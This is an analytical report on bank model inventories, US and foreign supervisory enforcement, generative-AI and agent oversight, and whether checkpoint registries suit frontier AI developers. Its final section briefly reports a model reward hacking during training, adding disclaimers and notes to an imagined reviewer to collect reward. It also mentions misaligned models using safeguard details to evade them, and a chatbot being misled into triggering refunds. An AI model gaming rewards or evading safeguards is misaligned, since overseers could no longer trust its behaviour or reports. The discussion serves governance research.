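The figures in this example are invented. A developer saves 2,000 checkpoints in a year. Software logs all of them, and someone spends one minute looking at each entry. Forty checkpoints each get a two-day check, which might compare the checkpoint with its parent checkpoint on a set of standard tasks. Four of those forty go on to a full evaluation. Each full evaluation takes 200 person-days. A working day is eight hours.

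| Work | Checkpoints | Time for each | Total person-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic entry and short review | 2,000 | 1 minute | 4 |
| Brief check | 40 | 2 person-days | 80 |
| Full evaluation | 4 | 200 person-days | 800 |
| All work | | | 884 |

Listing checkpoints accounts for about 0.5% of the work. One more full evaluation would take as much work as reviewing the entries for another 96,000 checkpoints, so the developer gains almost nothing by keeping the registry short.

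If every entry triggers the two-day check, the brief checks take 4,000 person-days instead of 80, and the total rises to 4,804, more than five times as much. At 220 working days a year, the developer would need 22 people instead of four. Engineers would also have a reason to leave checkpoints off the list, because each entry would add two days of work. Banks have faced a milder form of this pressure. When the UK regulator broadened its definition of a model, experts quoted in Risk.net's *New BoE rules could force banks to cull multiplying models* warned that the extra validation work might make banks use fewer models.

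Listing takes little staff time only if it is automated. If engineers spent an hour filling in each entry by hand, listing would take 250 person-days, or about 22% of the total. Two engineers building the software for six months would add 220 person-days in the first year, far more than the reviews. One minute per entry is only enough to glance at facts that software has recorded, such as the parent checkpoint and the location of the weights. Someone would have to write down the purpose and restrictions for the few dozen checkpoints that staff use.

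The example also assumes that a one-minute review picks the right 40. A bank can see the size of a loan book before anyone validates the model behind it, but a developer doesn't know what a checkpoint can do until someone tests it. The reviewer has to rely on facts already on record, such as how much training the checkpoint has had since the last full evaluation, what tools it has, and who can use it.

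The developer can test this sorting by giving the two-day check to a random sample of the 1,960 checkpoints that would otherwise get none. A sample of 50 would take 100 person-days. If none of the 50 needed closer attention, the developer still could not rule out, at the usual 95% confidence level, that more than 100 of the 1,960 did. To be equally confident that fewer than 20 did, the developer would have to check about 270 and find none that needed it. This would take 540 person-days, roughly a seventh of the time needed to check all 1,960.

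## How inventories have been enforced

Banks bore these costs to follow SR 11-7, which was guidance without the force of law, so leaving a model off the inventory was not an offence. Managers still had reason to keep the inventory because the examiners who asked for it also graded the bank and advised on what it would be allowed to do next.

### From an examiner's question to a public order

Bank examiners can review a bank before anything goes wrong. For banking groups with at least $100 billion in assets, the Federal Reserve appoints a dedicated team that meets managers regularly and reads internal risk reports, according to its 2023 review of Silicon Valley Bank. A regional bank gets one main contact and periodic examinations. An examiner who wants to review a bank's models can start by asking for the inventory, and a bank without one has to explain why.

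If the answer is poor, the examiner can issue a matter requiring attention, a confidential finding of a problem that management must correct. The urgent version is a matter requiring immediate attention. Silicon Valley Bank received three of these in May 2022 and had 90 days to respond. Examiners keep a finding open until they accept that the bank has fixed the problem, which can take years.

Examiners use their findings to rate banks. Under a scheme known as CAMELS, they grade every insured bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk. Weak control of models can count against a bank under management or market risk. The public rarely sees these grades. Large banking groups are also graded on a separate three-part scale. Under the rules the Federal Reserve described in 2023, a large group counted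 as "well managed" only if it had one of the top two grades on all three parts. Losing that status can stop a group from buying other companies or entering new businesses.

Supervisors also have leverage over banks that need their approval. Banks need permission to merge and, where the capital rules allow it, to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. Supervisors can attach conditions to that permission. When the OCC approved a change in control of M.Y. Safra Bank in New York in 2013, it required the bank to sign an operating agreement. The OCC's *In the Matter of M.Y. Safra Bank, FSB* (2020), a consent order, begins by citing that agreement.

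Enforcement action is the last step. The Federal Reserve's *LISCC supervisory program enforcement actions operating manual* (2026), written for staff who supervise the largest groups, lists four grounds for it: violations of law, unsafe or unsound practices, breaches of fiduciary duty, and violations of earlier orders. Departing from guidance is not one of them. The action may be a private memorandum of understanding or a formal cease-and-desist order, which is generally public. Matters requiring attention don't count as enforcement actions.

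Supervisors who consider a bank's control of its models unsafe can order it to keep an inventory. The order turns good practice into a legal duty for that bank, whatever the guidance says, because breaking an order is itself a ground for further action. Managers therefore have good reason to correct the inventory at the first request, while the problem is still private and takes only staff time to fix.

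### Stress-test objections

In the 2010s the Federal Reserve also had a tool backed by regulation. Each year it ran stress tests on large banks and reviewed their capital plans, including planned dividends and share buybacks. It could object to a plan on "qualitative" grounds if it did not trust how the bank had reached its figures, even if the bank had enough capital.

According to the Federal Reserve's *Qualitative Assessment Framework, Process, and Summary of Results*, published with the 2018 results, reviewers spent three months on banks' capital plans and rated each bank in six areas. One area, internal controls, included the validation of estimation methods. The reviewers based their ratings on existing Federal Reserve guidance. Poor model risk management could therefore help to block a dividend, although the guidance on models could not block one by itself.

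American Banker's *Risk Controls at Santander, Deutsche Fall Short in Fed's Eyes* describes objections to HSBC and RBS Citizens in 2014 over "significant deficiencies" in their planning. The Federal Reserve (2015) then objected to the plans of Deutsche Bank Trust Corporation and Santander Holdings USA, and the Federal Reserve (2016) objected to both again. No bank failed on quantitative grounds in either year. Bank of America in 2015 and Morgan Stanley in 2016 avoided objections but had to submit new plans.

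The 2018 objection to Deutsche Bank's DB USA Corporation is the only one in which the Federal Reserve clearly cited model governance as a reason. It found material weaknesses in the firm's data, in its forecasts of revenues and losses, and in its risk management functions, "including model risk management and internal audit". Model risk management is one item in a long list, and the published reasons do not mention an inventory.

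The same review found internal controls below expectations "in many instances", partly because of ineffective model risk management. Yet only one firm received an objection. The others had to submit a plan to fix the weaknesses listed in their confidential letters, so regulators enforced the model guidance at most banks out of public view.

A Federal Reserve objection could do less financial harm than it might seem. Objections stopped the US units of Deutsche Bank and Santander from distributing capital to their parent companies, according to IBTimes UK's *Deutsche Bank and Santander fail US Federal Reserve's annual stress test*, but Deutsche Bank said in 2015 that its unit had planned no dividend or share repurchase anyway. A commentator in Banker & Tradesman's *30 US Bank Holding Companies Pass Fed's Latest Stress Test* thought the 2016 objections did little financial harm but considerably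 harmed the banks' reputations.

Embarrassment can still lead a bank to spend more on controls. Deutsche Bank said in 2015 that it had hired 1,300 people to improve its systems and controls, and over 500 more across its US control functions. The objections of 2016 and 2018 came after that hiring.

The Federal Reserve's report on the 2019 plans shows that by that year the Fed could raise a qualitative objection against only five firms. Its power to do so was narrowing well before the agencies replaced the model guidance.

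### What public orders require

Santander's US holding company also signed a written agreement with the Federal Reserve in July 2015, after an inspection found deficiencies in governance, risk management, capital planning and liquidity. The agreement lasted about three years, until the Federal Reserve ended it in August 2018 (Federal Reserve, 2018). The deficiencies are too broad to show how much models contributed to them.

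The London Whale orders criticised JPMorgan's models in 2013. In money-laundering cases, however, regulators were "generally silent" on model risk management until 2020, according to *BSA/AML and Sanctions Model Risk Management Practical Recommendations and Lessons Learned*, advice from the consultancy Stout. That changed with the M.Y. Safra order, which required "periodic independent validation of the models and filtering thresholds" in the bank's monitoring systems, as quoted by ACFCS, an association of financial-crime specialists. The validation was meant to ensure that the systems captured all accounts and transactions.

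A validator can hardly meet that term without knowing which models and thresholds the bank runs, so the bank probably needed a list of them. The quoted term requires validation, though, not a list. The OCC's stated grounds for the order included violations of law on money-laundering controls. The bank's duty to validate came from the order, so the OCC did not need the 2011 guidance to be binding.

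In a later order, the OCC (2024) found unsafe or unsound practices in a bank's "transaction monitoring and models", as well as in its staffing, audit and training, among other areas. Public orders that cite a missing or incomplete inventory as a ground are hard to find. Perhaps the fault is seldom serious enough alone to prompt a public order, or perhaps banks correct it after a private finding, but the public record doesn't show which.

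Regulators could have given an inventory requirement more force. In another order, the OCC (2024) treated non-compliance with its Heightened Standards for risk management at large banks as an unsafe or unsound practice in itself. Those standards are an appendix to the OCC's regulations. SR 11-7 was only a letter with guidance attached, so an examiner had to argue that a particular gap made the bank unsafe.

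### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after customers tried to withdraw about $42 billion. The Federal Reserve then released years of examination letters and reports. *Regulators Offer Candid Assessment of the Root Causes for SVB and Signature*, a commentary by the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend, called the release unprecedented. The documents allow an unusually good test of whether examiners respond to faulty models in time.

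The bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lose value when interest rates rise. It measured this risk with two models. One estimated how a rate change would affect the next year's interest income, and the other estimated how it would affect the present value of the bank's assets minus its liabilities. The risk estimated by the second model exceeded the bank's own limits for most of the period from September 2020 to October 2022.

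In April 2022 managers changed an assumption in the second model so that deposits appeared to stay at the bank longer. Because long-lasting deposits are a better match for long-term bonds, the reported risk fell, even though the bonds and customers were the same. The Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of its review, calls the change poorly supported. JPMorgan had likewise responded to a breached limit by adopting a new model in 2012.

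| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| December 2020 | Internal audit findings on the rate models begin: wrong data inputs, weak governance |
| 2020 and 2021 examinations | Examiners see problems such as missing back-testing and sensitivity tests, but issue no formal finding |
| January 2022 | The bank discusses assuming longer-lasting deposits |
| April 2022 | The bank makes the change and presents a list of gaps in its management of rate risk; examiners record no concern |
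| 15 November 2022 | Examiners issue a matter requiring attention, which calls the simulations unreliable |
| 10 March 2023 | The bank fails |
| Third quarter of 2023 | Examiners had planned a full examination of interest-rate risk |

The formal finding came almost two years after the first audit findings and less than four months before the failure. By then the model had predicted rising income while actual income fell, and managers had concluded that the models were unreliable. Examiners caught the fault from its results, after it had had time to do harm.

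Staffing was part of the problem. While Silicon Valley Bank was in the regional group, one examiner covered interest-rate risk, and sometimes liquidity and model risk management as well, in two or three weeks. Good profits also made the bank's weaknesses seem less urgent. The Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023) notes that supervisors had identified various problems but did not lower the bank's overall rating until August 2022.

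Examiners had 31 open findings against the bank when it failed, 12 of them urgent and the oldest from June 2019. Only one was about interest-rate modelling. The Federal Reserve's review concluded from board papers that managers were fixing problems in response to examiners' findings but not looking for problems themselves. At such a bank, a weakness that examiners mention but don't formally raise may get no attention.

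A more complete inventory would probably have changed little here, because everyone concerned knew the model existed. An entry showing the new deposit assumption next to the breached limit might have helped if it had gone to someone with the power to reject the assumption. The reviewers found no evidence that managers had told the full board about the breaches.

Critics concluded that examiners had focused on the wrong things. Kupiec (2023) told the Senate Banking Committee that none of the supervisors' communications dealt with the financial consequences of the bank's interest-rate risk. The November finding dealt with a related but different subject, the reliability of the simulations. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) said the Federal Reserve's work on the bank resembled "examination-as-management consulting" and wanted examiners redirected to core financial risks.

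In its review, the Federal Reserve partly blamed a change in its culture. Staff said that from about 2018 they had felt pressure to reduce the burden on banks and to gather more evidence before criticising one. No formal policy required this, and the Federal Reserve acknowledged that the effect on Silicon Valley Bank was hard to judge. Both accounts can be true. Supervisors might have had more time for the bank's interest-rate models if they had made fewer findings about process, but a higher standard of proof would have delayed a finding on those models even further, because the bank looked healthy until the models had already failed.

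### Guidance that examiners may not enforce

In 2018 the agencies issued a public statement distinguishing guidance from law, and in 2021 they turned it into rules. Under these rules, guidance describes expectations and good practice but does not have the force of law. Examiners could still use SR 11-7 as an example of sound practice, but they could not criticise a bank merely for "non-compliance" with it.

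SR 26-2 itself states that non-compliance "will not result in supervisory criticism". A footnote to that sentence in the Federal Reserve text cites the 2021 rules, so the April 2026 change was more in tone than in law. Under the same footnote, supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices "stemming from insufficient management of model risk".

The FDIC's covering letter says that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) and the joint text make the same promise without that word. An FDIC examiner might read "alone" as permission to cite a missing inventory alongside some other weakness. The footnote already allows much the same, so the difference is probably small.

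An examiner who finds a bank without a model inventory must now show a problem that resulted, such as an unlisted model that misprices loans badly enough to threaten the bank. That is difficult before the losses occur, and harder without a list of models to start from.

New policies on examiners' findings may affect inventories more than that sentence does. In October 2025 the OCC and the FDIC proposed limiting matters requiring attention mainly to violations of law and practices that could materially harm a bank's finances. That autumn the Federal Reserve told its examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less effort on processes and documentation. An inventory is documentation, and an examiner can rarely show that one incomplete entry puts a bank's finances at risk.

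Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has called on regulators to scrap the recent policies that set a higher threshold for criticising banks, arguing that they could obstruct the oversight needed to stay ahead of risks from AI. The case of Silicon Valley Bank supports part of this objection, because the problems flagged early there looked like faults of process until they led to losses. Supporters of the policies can cite the 30 open findings on other subjects in the same case.

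### The UK and Canada

SS1/23 also sets out a regulator's expectations rather than binding rules, although the UK's Prudential Regulation Authority, which issued it, has separate binding rules that require firms to have effective risk management. The important difference is that a bank must give a named senior manager overall responsibility for model risk management, and UK law allows regulators to penalise senior managers who fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a breach in their area.

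A named manager has a personal reason to want the inventory complete, because an unlisted model that causes a scandal will be hard to explain. However, naming a manager may only add paperwork, and the regulator does not appear to have published a penalty against a manager under SS1/23. Nor does it guarantee accurate entries, since some inventories in 2025 contradicted their own firms' policies.

Canada's Guideline E-23 is also guidance, and it takes effect in 2027, so it has no enforcement record yet. OSFI can raise weaknesses with an institution in private, and under the Bank Act it can direct a bank to stop an unsafe or unsound practice. On paper, this resembles the American system before the retreat. OSFI has not promised banks that they will escape criticism if they ignore E-23.

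### Why banks kept their lists

One reading of the record is that banks kept model inventories because examiners asked for them. The needless annual validations at small banks fit this reading. In 2013, some large banks also had trouble identifying the models behind their own capital plans, which is odd if they needed an inventory to run the business. Silicon Valley Bank's managers fixed the problems that examiners cited.

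The other reading is that banks found the lists useful and would have kept them without pressure from supervisors. A list can expose duplicate models, and a validation team needs one to plan its year. Heads of model risk mostly defended SR 11-7, though they had an interest in protecting their budgets. The agencies now call inventories common practice, but they became common during fifteen years of supervision, so either their usefulness or the supervision could explain why.

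Banks probably need a list of the models behind their largest portfolios even if no one requires it, while entries for minor and retired models, and fields that are rarely read, depended more on examiners. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, says banks and their suppliers relied heavily on the old guidance, so its wording may survive in bank policies and contracts for some time. Inventories would then look voluntary even though banks kept them partly out of habit.

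Banks' behavior after April 2026 could help distinguish between the readings. The total number of listed models is a poor measure, because a bank using the narrower definition of a model can drop a thousand spreadsheets without neglecting anything that still counts. Researchers would have to follow a fixed set of models that meet both definitions and check whether their entries stay current. If examiners were the main reason for the lists, restrictions and review dates should become outdated first, and fewer banks should search annually for unlisted models. The 62% in ProSight's 2026 survey can serve as a baseline for that search.

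It would be useful to compare banks just below and just above the $30 billion threshold, and American banks with and without large British or Canadian operations. A group that must satisfy British or Canadian regulators may keep one inventory for the whole firm, so purely domestic banks are a better test of how well banks keep records unsupervised.

Counts of public orders will help less. Ncontracts (2026), a compliance vendor's tally, shows no OCC action against an institution in August 2026, but one month without an action proves nothing, and public orders over inventories were already rare. Counts of the private findings about models that each agency opens and closes would be far more informative, and the agencies could publish them without naming a bank.

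Records of use may be the best evidence of whether an inventory is useful. Inventory software can log who opens an entry and what they do next. The inventory is useful if lending managers consult it before reusing a model, or stop a launch because of a restriction they found there. Visits that come almost entirely from the validation team in the weeks before an examination suggest that it probably isn't.

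## How bank supervisors treat generative AI and agents

Banks now use the kinds of AI that frontier developers make, including generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks, for example by running software or moving money. US guidance on model risk has not covered these systems since April 2026, so a US bank that wants them in its inventory has had to decide for itself what to list.

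### Why one entry per model stops working

Suppose a bank licenses one language model from a vendor. Complaints staff use it to summarise letters, lawyers to compare contracts, and loan officers to extract income figures from payslips. If the model has only one inventory entry, its stated purpose has to be something like "working with text", which is too vague for validators to test. Good results on contracts are poor evidence that the model reads payslips accurately, and a wrong income figure does more harm than a clumsy summary. McKinsey warns that a single risk rating for the whole model may therefore understate the risk of its most consequential use.

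The vendor also decides when the model changes. Some vendors let customers stay on a dated version for a while but eventually retire it. One update can put the validation of all three uses in doubt on the same day, and the bank may not know what the vendor changed.

Another difficulty is that the same request can produce different answers. If the model misreads a particular payslip one time in a hundred, a validator who runs that payslip 20 times has only about an 18% chance of seeing the error:

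1 − 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.18

The validator would need about 300 runs for a 95% chance. An inventory field for whether the model is working properly therefore needs to record an error rate and the number of trials behind it, rather than a yes or no.

An agent's inventory entry also has to cover its permissions, as does the entry for a checkpoint with new tools. A language model that poses a minor risk when it can only read account records poses a serious one when it can send payments.

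### From a list of models to a list of uses

McKinsey recommends that banks decide whether to list a system based on its role in decisions, not its method, and that they approve and rate each use separately. Many AI products combine a language model with written instructions, fixed rules, the bank's data and outside services, so it is often unclear which part is "the model".

A bank also needs to link each use on its list to an entry for the underlying model, with its vendor and version. Suppose a bank lists 120 uses that rely on five language models, and one of those models supports 80 of the uses. Without the links, the bank could not quickly find those 80 when the vendor updates the model and start with the few that can affect customers' money.

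Uses are also harder to find than models. A bank usually has to buy or build a model, but an employee can create a new use by typing a different request. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of European banks let each business area identify and develop its own AI uses, and only 25% left this entirely to a central team. Listing every request would be impractical, so a workable threshold might be to list a use once other people rely on its results without redoing the work, or once the system can change anything outside the conversation.

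### US supervisors before November 2026

The OCC had similarly asked for an inventory of AI uses in its 2021 handbook. That request lapsed with the handbook when the agencies issued SR 26-2. In a footnote to the new guidance, the agencies excluded generative and agentic AI because these technologies were novel and rapidly evolving. Other AI, such as a machine-learning model that scores payments for fraud, stayed within scope if it met the narrower definition of a model.

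The agencies also promised a request for information, a formal way of collecting views before deciding on policy. They do not appear to have published it by early December 2026.

Meanwhile, the Treasury released a lexicon of AI terms and a risk management framework for financial firms. *U.S. Treasury Releases AI Risk Management Tools for Financial Institutions*, by the law firm Krieg DeVault, describes them as aids to secure and consistent adoption. *Banking's AI Rulebook*, by the consultancy FTI Consulting, warns that firms without a basic inventory of their AI use will struggle to decide what to do first under that framework. Campbell's *Bowman* (2026) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, favoured lighter oversight of low-risk uses. Supervisors can apply it only if banks can identify which of their uses are low-risk.

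Three US regulators, including the Federal Reserve, have questioned banks about their use of AI, according to *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, a Reuters report based on unnamed sources (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026). The regulators asked whether banks used Chinese-developed technology, whether they used agents in cyber defence, and whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. The question about Chinese technology is hard to answer without an inventory that records where models come from, since a vendor may have built its product on someone else's model.

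State regulators were the first to publish a guide for their examiners. On 16 September 2026 the Conference of State Bank Supervisors released a resource for assessing AI at state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms, according to its news release, carried by Targeted News Service. The resource contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use, and state agencies supervise about 79% of US banks (by number, not assets), as Pape reported in *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

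PYMNTS's *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (2026) notes that the guide includes generative AI. A state examiner could therefore ask a small state bank detailed questions about a chatbot, while federal model risk guidance generally covered neither the chatbot nor the bank's loan models. PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026) reports that by November state regulators were making AI part of routine supervision, with more concrete expectations about documentation.

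### OCC Bulletin 2026-54

On 4 November 2026 the OCC published its own framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence*, as Bulletin 2026-54. The title is misleading for anyone outside the US government because the OCC, following an executive order, uses "super intelligence" for everything it previously called artificial intelligence, including programs that draft emails.

The OCC tells examiners that AI mostly adds to risks banks already manage, such as bad loans or failed operations, so they should not treat it as a separate category of risk. They should judge each use mainly by what could go wrong, how much authority the bank has given the system, and how closely people oversee it, and less by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff with drafts.

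SR 26-2 excludes the drafting model as generative AI. It excludes the agent as agentic AI and probably also as a set of fixed rules. A bank that listed only what the April guidance covers would list neither. The OCC's approach is better for systems that act, because the harm an agent can do depends more on its permissions than on its mathematics.

Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes what a bank may document before it deploys a system and again after a material change. The inventory may link the system's permitted actions and other limits to its owner, origin, degree of autonomy, monitoring arrangements, and plans for continuing operations if it fails. The table below applies these items to a hypothetical agent that handles disputed card payments.

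| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| What it is designed to do | Read a customer's dispute and refund payments of up to $200 |
| What it is not designed to do | Close accounts or decide fraud cases |
| Who or what may start it | Call-centre staff; the bank's chatbot |
| Data and systems it may use | Card transactions; the refund system |
| When a person must step in | Refunds over $200; a customer's third dispute in a month |
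| Owner | Head of card services |
| Provenance | A vendor's language model, version of 1 October 2026; instructions written by the bank |
| Autonomy | Acts alone up to the limit, while staff watch and can stop it |
| Monitoring | Total refunds each day, with an alert at $50,000 |
| Continuity | Staff handle refunds if the bank suspends the agent |

The bank's software could enforce much of this entry, for example by rejecting any refund above $200 from this agent. A limit on how staff interpret a loan-default estimate is much harder to build into software.

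The entry for who may start the agent matters more than it may seem. In the example, the bank's chatbot can start the refund agent, so anyone who misleads the chatbot may be able to obtain a refund. The OCC treats an agent's permissions and access to tools as part of what an attacker could exploit. It also mentions outside agents that deal with the bank through its ordinary channels. A bank cannot list a customer's agent and may not know that one is using its website, so it has to rely on controls over the channel.

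The framework is optional. Morrison Foerster notes that it sets no expectations for banks and contains no enforceable standards, and the firm's summary uses "may" almost throughout. But banks typically comply closely with such guidance, as Schroeder reported for Reuters in *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (2026). A compliance manager who knows what the examiner has been told to consider will probably prepare answers. Only the OCC issued the framework, so it does not direct examiners at the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

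The OCC states that the framework implies no requirement to add up AI risk across the bank. This omission is harder to defend, because the main reason for a firm-wide inventory in 2011 was to help banks see their model risk as a whole. The case for adding up risk is stronger when one language model supports 80 uses, since a single fault or outage at the vendor could affect all of them at once.

### Singapore and the Financial Stability Board

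The Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank, went further in guidelines it proposed in November 2025. It would expect financial institutions to identify where they use AI, including generative AI and agents, keep an accurate and current inventory of those uses, and rate each one by its impact, its complexity and the institution's reliance on it. Such guidelines lack the force of law, as SR 11-7 did, but they state an expectation, whereas the OCC describes an option.

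The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators from the major economies, has focused more on the financial system as a whole. Its October 2025 report on monitoring AI adoption covers how authorities can track AI across many firms, and in particular how they can track the firms' dependence on a few suppliers. Authorities could measure that dependence much better if each bank's inventory linked its uses of AI to the underlying models. Banks would also need to name the models in the same way, or two banks with the same supplier might appear to have different suppliers.

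### How many banks have adapted

McKinsey's survey found that fewer than 30% of European banks had brought generative and agentic AI into their model risk frameworks.

| Step taken for generative AI | Done | In progress |
|---|---|---|
| Updated model governance | 29% | 36% |
| Updated the definition of a model | 32% | 32% |
| Created dedicated validation teams (including for agents) | 25% | 14% |
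| Wrote validation standards | 18% | 32% |
| Gave developers guidelines | 14% | 43% |
| Built dedicated validation tools | 4% | 43% |

These percentages probably describe a small group of banks. The smallest sample that could produce all of them is 28 banks. If 28 banks answered, only one had built dedicated validation tools, and the gap between 29% and 32% is a single bank.

More banks have rewritten their definitions and policies than have developed ways to test the systems, and some have set up a validation team before writing standards for it to apply. A bank whose policy counts generative AI as a model may therefore have inventory entries that nobody can yet validate properly. The figures are weak evidence about US banks, whose supervisors removed generative AI from the model guidance.

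### Whether the exclusion was right

The argument for the exclusion starts with the pace of change. The opinion article *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* (Stanley, 2026) says regulators have signalled that progress is too fast for definitive guidance to be practical. Detailed standards for validating a chatbot could be out of date within a year, and banks would keep following them because examiners would still refer to them. Small banks carried out needless annual validations under SR 11-7, which shows how long a misreading can last. McKinsey's figures also support waiting, because very few banks had the tools to run the tests that supervisors would have asked for.

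As Stanley argues, the exclusion did not free banks from managing the risk. Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026) that examiners have usable tools even without new rules.

Opponents of the federal agencies' approach want explicit rules. A group of attorneys general urged Congress to move in the opposite direction from the agencies, as Pape reported in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* (2026). The limits on examiners' criticism that Law360 reported on also matter here, because existing tools are less useful if examiners hesitate to use them.

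The exclusion may also distort what banks build. An owner who wants to avoid validation can now point out that a program contains a language model, where before they could have called it a tool. For example, a system might use a language model to read a borrower's emails and pass the result to a conventional scoring formula. SR 26-2 may cover the formula but not the language model that supplies its data, although an error in either would produce the same wrong score. There is no public evidence that banks have exploited this, and a bank with sensible policies would check the whole system.

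Generative AI and agents are changing quickly, which justifies holding back on validation standards but not leaving these systems off the inventory. A bank can record that loan officers use a vendor's model to read payslips, and who is responsible for it, without knowing how best to test it. If the model later proves unreliable, the bank can use that record to find the affected loans. The agencies could have kept generative AI and agents within the inventory passage of SR 26-2, which only describes common practice, and excluded them from the rest.

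The OCC's framework now fills part of that gap for the banks the OCC supervises. The agencies could fill another part with their promised request for information if they use it to ask how many AI uses each bank has listed, how staff found them, and how many they found only after something went wrong.

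## Whether the precedent carries over to frontier AI developers

Anyone who wants AI developers to copy bank inventories is making an argument by analogy. It runs:

1. Model inventories improved banks' control of their models.
2. Frontier developers have a similar record-keeping problem.
3. The institutions that kept bank inventories accurate exist at frontier developers, or someone can build them.
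4. Developers can bear the cost.
5. So developers should keep checkpoint registries on the bank pattern.

The claim about institutions is the weakest of these. The conclusion also has to hold in practice, and Anthropic's incidents of 2026 are one test of whether it does.

### Premise 1: inventories improved banks' control of their models

Surveys and supervisors' reports show that banks have inventories, pay staff to maintain them and use them to plan validations, but not that banks lost less money as a result. No published study appears to compare losses from model errors at banks with good and bad inventories. Such a study would be hard to do because banks faced other new requirements at the same time. The 2011 guidance also called for independent validation, and in the same period regulators raised capital requirements under Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008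 crisis. If model losses fell after 2011, the fall couldn't be attributed to any one of these changes.

The best-known failures don't support the premise either. JPMorgan's validators had reviewed the faulty value-at-risk model, and Silicon Valley Bank's managers and examiners both knew about its interest-rate models. A sceptic can fairly argue that people ignore problems even when an inventory records them.

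Defenders of inventories can concede that a list prevents no losses by itself and still argue that nobody can check or restrict a model they don't know about. In the Federal Reserve's 2013 review, the large banks with weaker practices kept poor lists and also missed checks, although that doesn't prove that one caused the other.

The weaker claim is enough to justify a registry that takes little effort to maintain. It also means a registry is only as useful as the checks it makes possible, so a developer with no evaluators to act on the list would gain little from keeping one.

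### Premise 2: developers have a similar record-keeping problem

Little is public about how frontier developers track their internal models. Stix and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that they had a significant gap in information about internal deployment, and no frontier developer appears to have published the design of its registry since. Most of what outsiders know comes from Anthropic's accounts of things that went wrong.

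In February 2026, Anthropic's engineers saw signs that its Mythos Preview model was learning to cheat during reinforcement learning. The model was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks where nobody had mentioned one, and adding disclaimers to its answers to collect a reward meant for honesty. The engineers discarded three days of training and resumed from a checkpoint saved before the behaviour appeared, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). To choose that checkpoint, they had to know when each one was saved and how the model had behaved around that time.

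Anthropic can also trace an old incident to a model version. In September it disclosed a break-in from the previous January and attributed it to what SecurityWeek called an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6. But in August the company was still building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker safeguards than intended, so presumably they could still do so then. A server that looks up a checkpoint's status before loading it would prevent some of these accidents.

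The pipeline in *SLAI T-Rex* is better documented, although it belongs to a research institute in Shenzhen that was adapting another company's models. Its registry records a model's identity separately from the address of the server that runs it, because staff can load new weights at the same address. The registry also grades each link in a checkpoint's history. A link is exact if the later stage read a manifest that the earlier stage wrote, weaker if software only matched two file paths, and "missing" if there is too little information to connect the two stages. Staff can register older runs afterwards, with whatever grade the evidence supports. None of the bank lists has a field for these grades, and banks could usefully add one.

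The same registry is weak at the last stage, because staff can start an evaluation without pointing it to a deployment record. The evaluation runs normally, but nobody can automatically trace its score to particular weights. That may suit a research team that wants good records, but a developer that wants control would have to stop the run.

### What researchers have proposed

Researchers have proposed much more than developers have described. Stix and colleagues want developers to write a system card, a document on a model's capabilities and safety tests, before staff start using the model, not only before its release. They also want developers to sort staff into tiers of access, and to create a technical team that oversees internal deployment day to day and a board that supervises the decisions.

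Charnock and colleagues list what a developer should disclose about its internal models, including how each one is related to the company's public models, what tasks it does, how long it typically works without a person steering it, which uses the company prohibits, and roughly how many employees have access. Most of these items correspond to fields in a bank's model inventory. A developer with a registry could copy the answers from it instead of assembling them afresh for every report.

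The most literal borrowing from banking is by Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, who adapts six mechanisms from Basel III. Banks under those rules need more capital for riskier assets. Mehta would similarly require more testing, isolation and auditing for models that could do more damage, as measured by a score:

effective compute-at-risk = training compute × autonomy × reach

Autonomy and reach are each rated from 0 to 1, relative to the most autonomous and most widely connected systems in the industry. A model with a training compute of 100 units, an autonomy of 0.5 and a reach of 0.1 scores 5. If staff then connect it to many more systems and its reach rises to 0.6, it scores 30, although its weights haven't changed. Mehta proposes recalculating the score whenever reach changes, and setting a minimum reach for very capable models so that a well-isolated one doesn't score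 zero.

These scores are rough estimates that still need to be calibrated in a pilot, which has not yet been run. They would serve much the same purpose as a bank's materiality tiers. Calculating them would require an up-to-date record of each checkpoint's tools and permissions.

### Where checkpoints differ from bank models

One objection to the precedent is that a bank's models mostly stay the same between updates, while a developer's may change every day. Kwon and Casper go further, arguing that an internal AI system can call on other AI systems, edit the code they depend on and start training runs that change later versions. An inventory needs distinct entries, but it can be hard to say where one such system ends and the next begins.

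Files of weights have clear boundaries, even if AI systems don't, and software can record each new file and each change of permission as it happens. Registering a checkpoint and its tools together as a separate entry deals with much of the remaining boundary problem. The registry would still miss how several agents behave together, even if each had an accurate entry. The Federal Reserve's records of its own stress-test models also missed how the models behaved together.

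A checkpoint registry is also far more sensitive than a bank's inventory of mortgage models, which would be of little use to a thief. From the registry, a thief could learn which weights are the most capable, where they are stored, which variants no longer refuse requests, and whose account to break into. Charnock and colleagues add that competitors could learn of a new training run long before release, and that an attacker or a misaligned model could use details of safeguards to evade them.

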